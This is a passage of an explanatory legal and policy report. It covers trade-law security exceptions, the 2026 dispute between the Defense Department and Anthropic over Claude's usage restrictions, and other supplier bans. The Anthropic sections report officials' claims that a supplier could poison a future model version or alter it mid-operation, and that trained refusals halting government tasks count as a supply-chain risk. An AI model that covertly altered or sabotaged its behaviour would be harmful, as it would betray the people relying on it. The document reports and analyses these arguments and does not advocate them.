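The argument applies only to what the supplier still controls, so it is more convincing for hosted apps and automatic updates than for weights that an American host has already downloaded. An official who worries about those weights has to argue that someone tampered with them before release, a claim about the product that researchers can at least partly test.

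Origin isn't always the reason for American measures, either. The Defense Department has also used its supply chain powers against Anthropic, an American company.

### The security exceptions in trade law

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid governments to discriminate between foreign suppliers or to favor domestic ones, but they contain exceptions for security. Under Article XXI of the WTO's agreement on goods, a member may take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in three situations, which concern nuclear materials, military supplies, and "war or other emergency in international relations". The agreement on services, which probably covers a hosted chatbot, has a nearly identical exception.

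The United States has long argued that the words "it considers" leave the decision entirely to the member. WTO panels, the small groups of experts who decide disputes, have disagreed.

| Panel report | Measure | Result of the security defence |
|---|---|---|
| Russia – Traffic in Transit, 2019 | Russian limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia | Accepted |
| Saudi Arabia – Intellectual Property Rights, 2020 | Stopping a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers, and not prosecuting a pirate of its channels | Accepted for the lawyers, rejected for the piracy |
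| United States – Steel and Aluminium, 2022 | American tariffs on both metals | Rejected |
| United States – Origin Marking, 2022 | Labelling goods from Hong Kong as made in China | Rejected |

In the Russian case, the panel let Russia define its own security interests but decided for itself whether an emergency existed. It also required the measure to be at least a plausible way of protecting those interests. In the Saudi case, the panel found that cutting off contact with Qataris plausibly served Saudi Arabia's security, but that letting a pirate steal a Qatari company's broadcasts did not.

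A government might struggle to justify a ban on a Chinese chatbot under the emergency exception. The steel panel decided that a worldwide glut of metal was not an emergency of the required kind, and the Hong Kong panel reached the same conclusion about tensions over the city's freedoms. Two countries that hold regular summits and keep a trade truce may have difficulty claiming an emergency in their relations. However, the United States appealed both decisions, and the WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, so neither decision is binding.

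Bans on government purchasing face even fewer limits. The main WTO agreements largely exempt what governments buy for their own use. A separate Government Procurement Agreement forbids discrimination only among its signatories. China applied to join in 2007 but is still not a member, so it has little basis for challenging an American procurement ban. The agreement also has a security exception for purchases "indispensable for national security or for national defence purposes", a phrase that no panel has interpreted.

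China's own measures look more vulnerable. The exemption for government purchasing doesn't cover an instruction to private companies about their security software. The data centre rule may also conflict with the WTO's agreement on subsidies, which prohibits subsidies that depend on using domestic goods. China could invoke security in its defence, and the United States would then be opposing a reading of the security exception that it has defended for years.

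Under trade law, a data protection order like Italy's has to meet a stricter standard than a security ban on the same app. The services agreement allows measures that are necessary to protect personal data if they don't discriminate arbitrarily or disguise a trade restriction, and panels ask whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. The stricter standard gives governments a reason to call a measure "security" when their real concern is privacy.

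### What buyers pay

The best-known estimates of the cost of excluding Chinese suppliers concern telecom equipment, and several come from interested parties. In 2019 the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, put the extra cost of banning Huawei and ZTE from European 5G networks at €55 billion. The same year, Oxford Economics estimated in a study commissioned by Huawei that excluding a major supplier would raise a country's 5G investment costs by 8 to 29%. The $4.98 billion that the FCC approved for replacing equipment in the United States is a more reliable figure because it totals carriers' claims that officials had checked.

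Reliable figures for AI products are harder to find. Experts cited in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in Chinese state media, predict that the American ban could raise AI costs. They are probably right that costs would rise, since CAISI found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than its closest American equivalent on most of the benchmarks it compared. The size of the increase depends on how much federal agencies were using DeepSeek.

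An agency can calculate what a ban costs it. Suppose it pays $300,000 a year for a tool that runs on DeepSeek's weights, an equivalent on an American model costs $450,000 a year, and switching costs $200,000 once. Over three years, the agency would pay an extra $150,000 a year plus the switching cost, or $650,000 in total. If the product never posed the stated risk, all of that would be spent on a false alarm, and much of it would go to the new supplier.

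Replacement security software may also stop fewer attacks than the product it replaces. Gil Geron, head of the Israeli company Orca Security, made this point about the Chinese directive when he told Bloomberg that denying companies such protection would be "a step in the wrong direction". Geron has an obvious interest in saying so, but a Chinese bank that replaced its firewall within six months would still have been wise to test the new one before switching.

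## Challenging, narrowing and lifting a measure

A supplier that considers a measure mistaken can ask a court to strike it down. The outcome depends heavily on which statute the government used. For example, in a 2026 dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic, the American company behind the AI model Claude, two courts judged largely the same events and reached opposite results.

### The dispute over Claude

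American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for defence work allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave the company a top-secret facility clearance while these terms were in force. In July 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

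That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

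Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, under two statutes.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 (2010) | Section 4713 of title 41 (2018, part of FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
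| Advance notice to the supplier | Not required by the statute | Required, unless national security is urgent |
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |
| Result for Anthropic | Won on 27 August | Lost on 25 September |

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March.

### Judge Lin's ruling

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the district court in northern California temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation and both public orders. In August she struck down the designation as unlawful retaliation.

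The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo written one business day after Hegseth's announcement by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also the department's negotiator with Anthropic. Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic replied with evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and that the department tests each new version first. The government did not dispute this evidence but argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

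The department's remaining reason was its distrust of Anthropic, which Michael's memo partly blamed on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for speech that the First Amendment protects. She also doubted that officials feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the same product, and the day after the determination Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "I think we are very close here."

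Lin found that the designation failed on other grounds too. She read section 3252 as targeting covert acts, not a supplier's open position on contract terms. Hegseth had declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the government's file showed that anyone had considered one. Anthropic had no chance to answer the accusations beforehand, although it could easily have corrected the mistake about remote access.

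Lin struck down the designation and the wider boycott, but the ruling leaves the department free to stop buying Claude. The government had already conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic.

The lawsuit had narrowed the measure months earlier. Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department assured the court that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Department of War, and that the designation did not stop them from using it to write software for a national security system. Hegseth's announcement had seemed to forbid both uses.

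### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Four weeks after Lin's decision, the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined.

The majority's argument depends on the meaning of two verbs. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, the judges took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow something. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude's design to deny a function when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. Its reasons don't matter, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in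 Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The judges found ample evidence of such a risk. Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped government users' tasks more than once. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which left the department unsure whether the model would work when needed. Some of this evidence looks weaker in Lin's account. She describes refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model rather than the version for national security users. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. She also found it undisputed that Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

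The majority answered the point about remote access by saying that Anthropic shapes every new version of Claude through training, and that the department can't keep using an old one forever. It accepted Hegseth's "clean break" as an alternative to studying every use of Claude. It also held that any failure to give advance notice was harmless, because the department sent its supporting materials on 19 March, considered Anthropic's reply and refused on 3 June to change its decision.

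That last argument is troubling because an official who has already announced a decision as final has a strong reason to reject the supplier's reply, and the rejection then becomes proof that earlier notice would have made no difference. Five weeks earlier, in a case about the lidar maker Hesai, the same court had required the Pentagon to give notice before putting a company on its list of Chinese military companies. As Lin quotes that decision, the court could not presume that an earlier chance to respond "would have had no effect".

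### Whether speech caused the exclusion

The two courts also disagreed about free speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning. The department had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January. It acted only when the company refused the contract clause, so the majority concluded that the refusal caused the exclusion.

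The timing can't settle this, because Amodei refused the clause and criticised the department's demand in the same public statement. The majority's history shows that the department tolerated general advocacy, but not that it would have taken the same action against a company that refused quietly. Michael's memo is better evidence for Lin's view, since it lists Anthropic's dealings with the press among the reasons the risk had grown. But the memo also lists the contract terms and the questions about the operation, so it doesn't prove that speech was decisive.

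When the evidence is this mixed, the burden of proof matters a lot. Once Anthropic had shown that speech was a substantial motive, Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted the same way without that motive, but the majority required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson did not reach the free speech question, because she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion. In her view, "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and covers only subversive acts carried out by deception, which excludes a supplier openly enforcing its contract. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the law's legislative history is also evidence against the majority's dictionary definitions.

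The older statute gives each side some support. In 2018 Congress wrote "manipulate" where the 2010 law has "subvert", and a court should probably assume that Congress chose the milder word deliberately. Congress also replaced "an adversary" with "any person", but that helps the majority less than it seems to. The change also makes sense on Henderson's reading, because a disgruntled American programmer who secretly plants a back door is not obviously an adversary.

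The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. A government lawyer who can use either statute will therefore prefer section 4713.

### What the rulings mean for restricted models

Suppose a supplier trains its model never to select a human target without a person's approval, writes the restriction into the contract, and shows the department how to test it. On Henderson's reading, the supplier poses no supply chain risk, and a department that dislikes the restriction can buy another model. On the majority's reading, the restriction itself can be the risk, even if the supplier describes it openly.

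Nearly every large AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, such as help with biological weapons, so the majority's definition could cover almost any of them. An agency head must still make the required findings about necessity and less intrusive measures, but a court that defers on both leaves the choice largely to the official. At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description also applies to the models of Anthropic's competitors, so it doesn't explain why the department excluded only Anthropic.

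The department does have a real problem, though, because a vendor's good intentions don't help a commander whose software refuses an order during an operation. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a vendor's power to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if the vendor doesn't intend sabotage. But the department can deal with this by testing the model and switching suppliers. It needs an exclusion only if it also wants to keep the model out of its contractors' work, and Lin thought that ordinary procurement rules might already cover that.

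A supplier can reduce its exposure by publishing a list of what it has trained the model to refuse, offering a separate government version and letting the customer decide when to install new versions. Anthropic had done at least the last two. Under Henderson's reading, this openness would protect Anthropic. After the majority's decision, openness mainly helps a supplier argue that a less intrusive measure is available, and some suppliers may find it safer to remove any restriction that an official objects to. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to decide whether to remove such restrictions.

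### The appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling in California, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*.

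The section 4713 exclusion remains in force. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it, describing the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". The court expedited the case but did not decide it until 206 days after the determination. In early March the department had given itself 180 days to remove Claude, so that period ended about three weeks before the court ruled on whether removal was lawful.

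### Germany's warning about Kaspersky

German courts moved much faster in 2022, but their test was easy for the government to meet. On 15 March 2022 the Federal Office for Information Security, Germany's cybersecurity agency, advised people to replace Kaspersky's antivirus software. It acted under section 7 of its governing law, which allows it to name a product publicly if there are sufficient indications that the product endangers IT security. The office argued that the Russian state could force Kaspersky to attack its customers, or could misuse the company's systems without its knowledge, but it did not claim that Kaspersky had done anything wrong.

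Kaspersky asked the administrative court in Cologne for an emergency order against the warning. The court refused on 1 April, 17 days after the warning, and the higher administrative court in Münster upheld the refusal on 28 April. The Cologne judges reasoned that antivirus software has such broad access to a computer that it amounts to a security gap once users can no longer trust its maker. Kaspersky had moved some of its data processing to Switzerland, but the court did not think this removed the danger. Like the D.C. Circuit, it did not accept a supplier's good intentions as a defence.

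In August 2022 the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk and the magazine *Der Spiegel* reported on internal documents which indicated that political considerations had played a part in the warning and that the office had coordinated closely with the interior ministry. Dennis-Kenji Kipker, a specialist in IT security law, thought the office had worked backwards from the result it wanted.

These reports don't show that the warning was wrong. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised the risk, and nobody can assess such a risk without thinking about politics. But the office's authority comes from its technical expertise, and readers couldn't tell how much of the warning rested on technical findings. The reports also appeared more than three months after the courts ruled.

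Section 7 requires the office to publicly correct information that turns out to be false. That duty is of little use to Kaspersky, because a statement that Moscow might one day coerce the company can hardly turn out to be false. The warning also had no expiry date, so the office never had to decide whether to renew it.

### South Korea's suspension of DeepSeek

South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, gave DeepSeek a realistic way to resume downloads of its app. DeepSeek admitted that it had not paid enough attention to Korean law and accepted the commission's recommendation to suspend new downloads from the evening of 15 February 2025. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open.

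On 24 April the commission announced its finding that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without asking for consent or disclosing this in its privacy policy. DeepSeek had also sent the text of users' prompts to Volcengine, the ByteDance cloud platform that appeared in NowSecure's test. DeepSeek said that it used the service to improve security and the user experience, and that it had stopped sending prompts there on 10 April. The commission considered the transfer unnecessary and told DeepSeek to have the earlier prompts deleted.

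DeepSeek also published a privacy policy in Korean, let users keep their prompts out of its training data and added an age check. The app returned to Korean app stores on 28 April, 72 days after the suspension began.

DeepSeek could fix what the commission objected to, and it could keep storing data in China if it met the legal conditions. Italy's suspension of ChatGPT ended similarly, after OpenAI answered the regulator's concerns.

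In May 2026 Bekos and colleagues found DeepSeek's website sharing users' data with ByteDance. This suggests that a regulator should repeat its test about six months after lifting a suspension. It doesn't show that DeepSeek broke its promises to the commission, because the researchers did not test the Korean app.

### The American drone exemptions

An agency can also keep a measure but reduce its scope. On 22 December 2025 the FCC, the American communications regulator, added all foreign-made drones and their critical components to its Covered List of equipment it considers a national security risk. New models on the list can't get the radio approval they need for sale in the United States. Models already approved stayed on sale, and owners could keep flying their drones.

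Sixteen days later, on 7 January 2026, the FCC exempted two groups of products until 1 January 2027, after the Defense Department advised that they did not currently pose an unacceptable risk. The first group is drones and components that the department has already vetted and placed on its Blue UAS list. The second is products that count as domestic under federal "Buy American" rules, which generally require American components to make up at least 65% of total component cost.

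The Blue UAS exemption is based on evidence, since somebody has examined those products. The department's list existed before December, so the FCC could have included this exemption from the start. The 65% rule is harder to justify on security grounds because it measures cost, so a drone might qualify even if its foreign parts include the radio or the flight controller. The rule mostly helps American manufacturers that still need foreign components, which may be sensible industrial policy but has little to do with whether a drone is safe.

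Neither exemption helps DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market. In December 2024 Congress gave DJI a chance to avoid listing by ordering a security agency to assess its products within a year. If no agency did so, DJI's equipment would go on the list automatically. DJI asked for the assessment, but no agency completed one. A supplier can't correct a measure if its only route depends on an agency that faces no penalty for failing to act.

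An AI ban could have exemptions like the one for Blue UAS products. For instance, DHS could exempt a named version of DeepSeek's weights after CAISI has tested it on an American host, and end the exemption when the agency installs a newer version.

### Safeguards and their cost in speed

These cases suggest five safeguards, most of which need not delay an urgent measure.

| Safeguard | What it could have changed | Cost in speed |
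|---|---|---|
| Notice to the supplier | Anthropic could have corrected the claim about remote access | Days or weeks, or none if an urgent measure comes first |
| Published reasons | Germans could have seen how far the Kaspersky warning rested on technical findings | Usually a day or two to write, longer if officials must remove secrets |
| A route to correction | DJI could have obtained an assessment | None at the start, but staff time later |
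| An expiry date | The German office would have had to reconsider its warning | None at the start, but work at each renewal |
| Independent review | A court could have ruled before the time for removing Claude ran out | None, unless the reviewer suspends the measure |

Of these, only notice can cause a long delay, and a rough calculation shows how long a delay is worthwhile. In the earlier example, a mistaken ban did 6 units of harm and a real risk that nobody addressed did 9. Suppose the 9 units build up evenly over 90 days, or 0.1 a day, and the official thinks there is a 50% chance that the risk is real. Suppose also that if the alarm is false, there is a 20% chance that the supplier's reply will prove it. Waiting d days for the reply then adds 0.5 × 0.1 × d units of harm on average, and the reply prevents 0.5 × 0.2 × 6 = 0.6. The two are equal at 12 days, so a longer wait isn't worthwhile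 under these assumptions.

If attackers are already using a flaw and the harm builds up ten times as fast, the limit falls to a little over one day. The official should act first and hear the supplier immediately afterwards. FASCSA's usual 30 days would be too long in both versions of this example, though it may suit a ban on a supplier whose products have been in use for years. Notice is also less valuable if the supplier can quickly get a mistaken order reversed, because the ban then does less than the full 6 units of harm.

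An expiry date matters mainly because it changes what happens by default. A FASCSA order stays in force unless an official ends it and risks being blamed. With an expiry date, somebody has to sign a renewal and give current reasons to keep a measure in force. A justified measure could lapse because a busy agency forgets to renew it, so the agency should start its review a month or two before the date.

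How long a measure should last depends on how quickly its evidence goes out of date. Six months seems reasonable for a ban based on tests of a particular AI model, because developers often replace their models. A ban based on the laws of the supplier's home country could last two years, because those laws change slowly. A warning about one software flaw might need only a week, as with OpenClaw.

Independent review is useful only if the reviewer can question the evidence. The German courts were quick, but they asked only whether there were sufficient indications of a danger. A better reviewer would also check whether the agency's reasons had changed since the decision. Judge Lin could check this because the government had put its entire file on the public docket. When much of the file is secret, a security-cleared panel could review it within, say, 60 days, while the measure stays in force.
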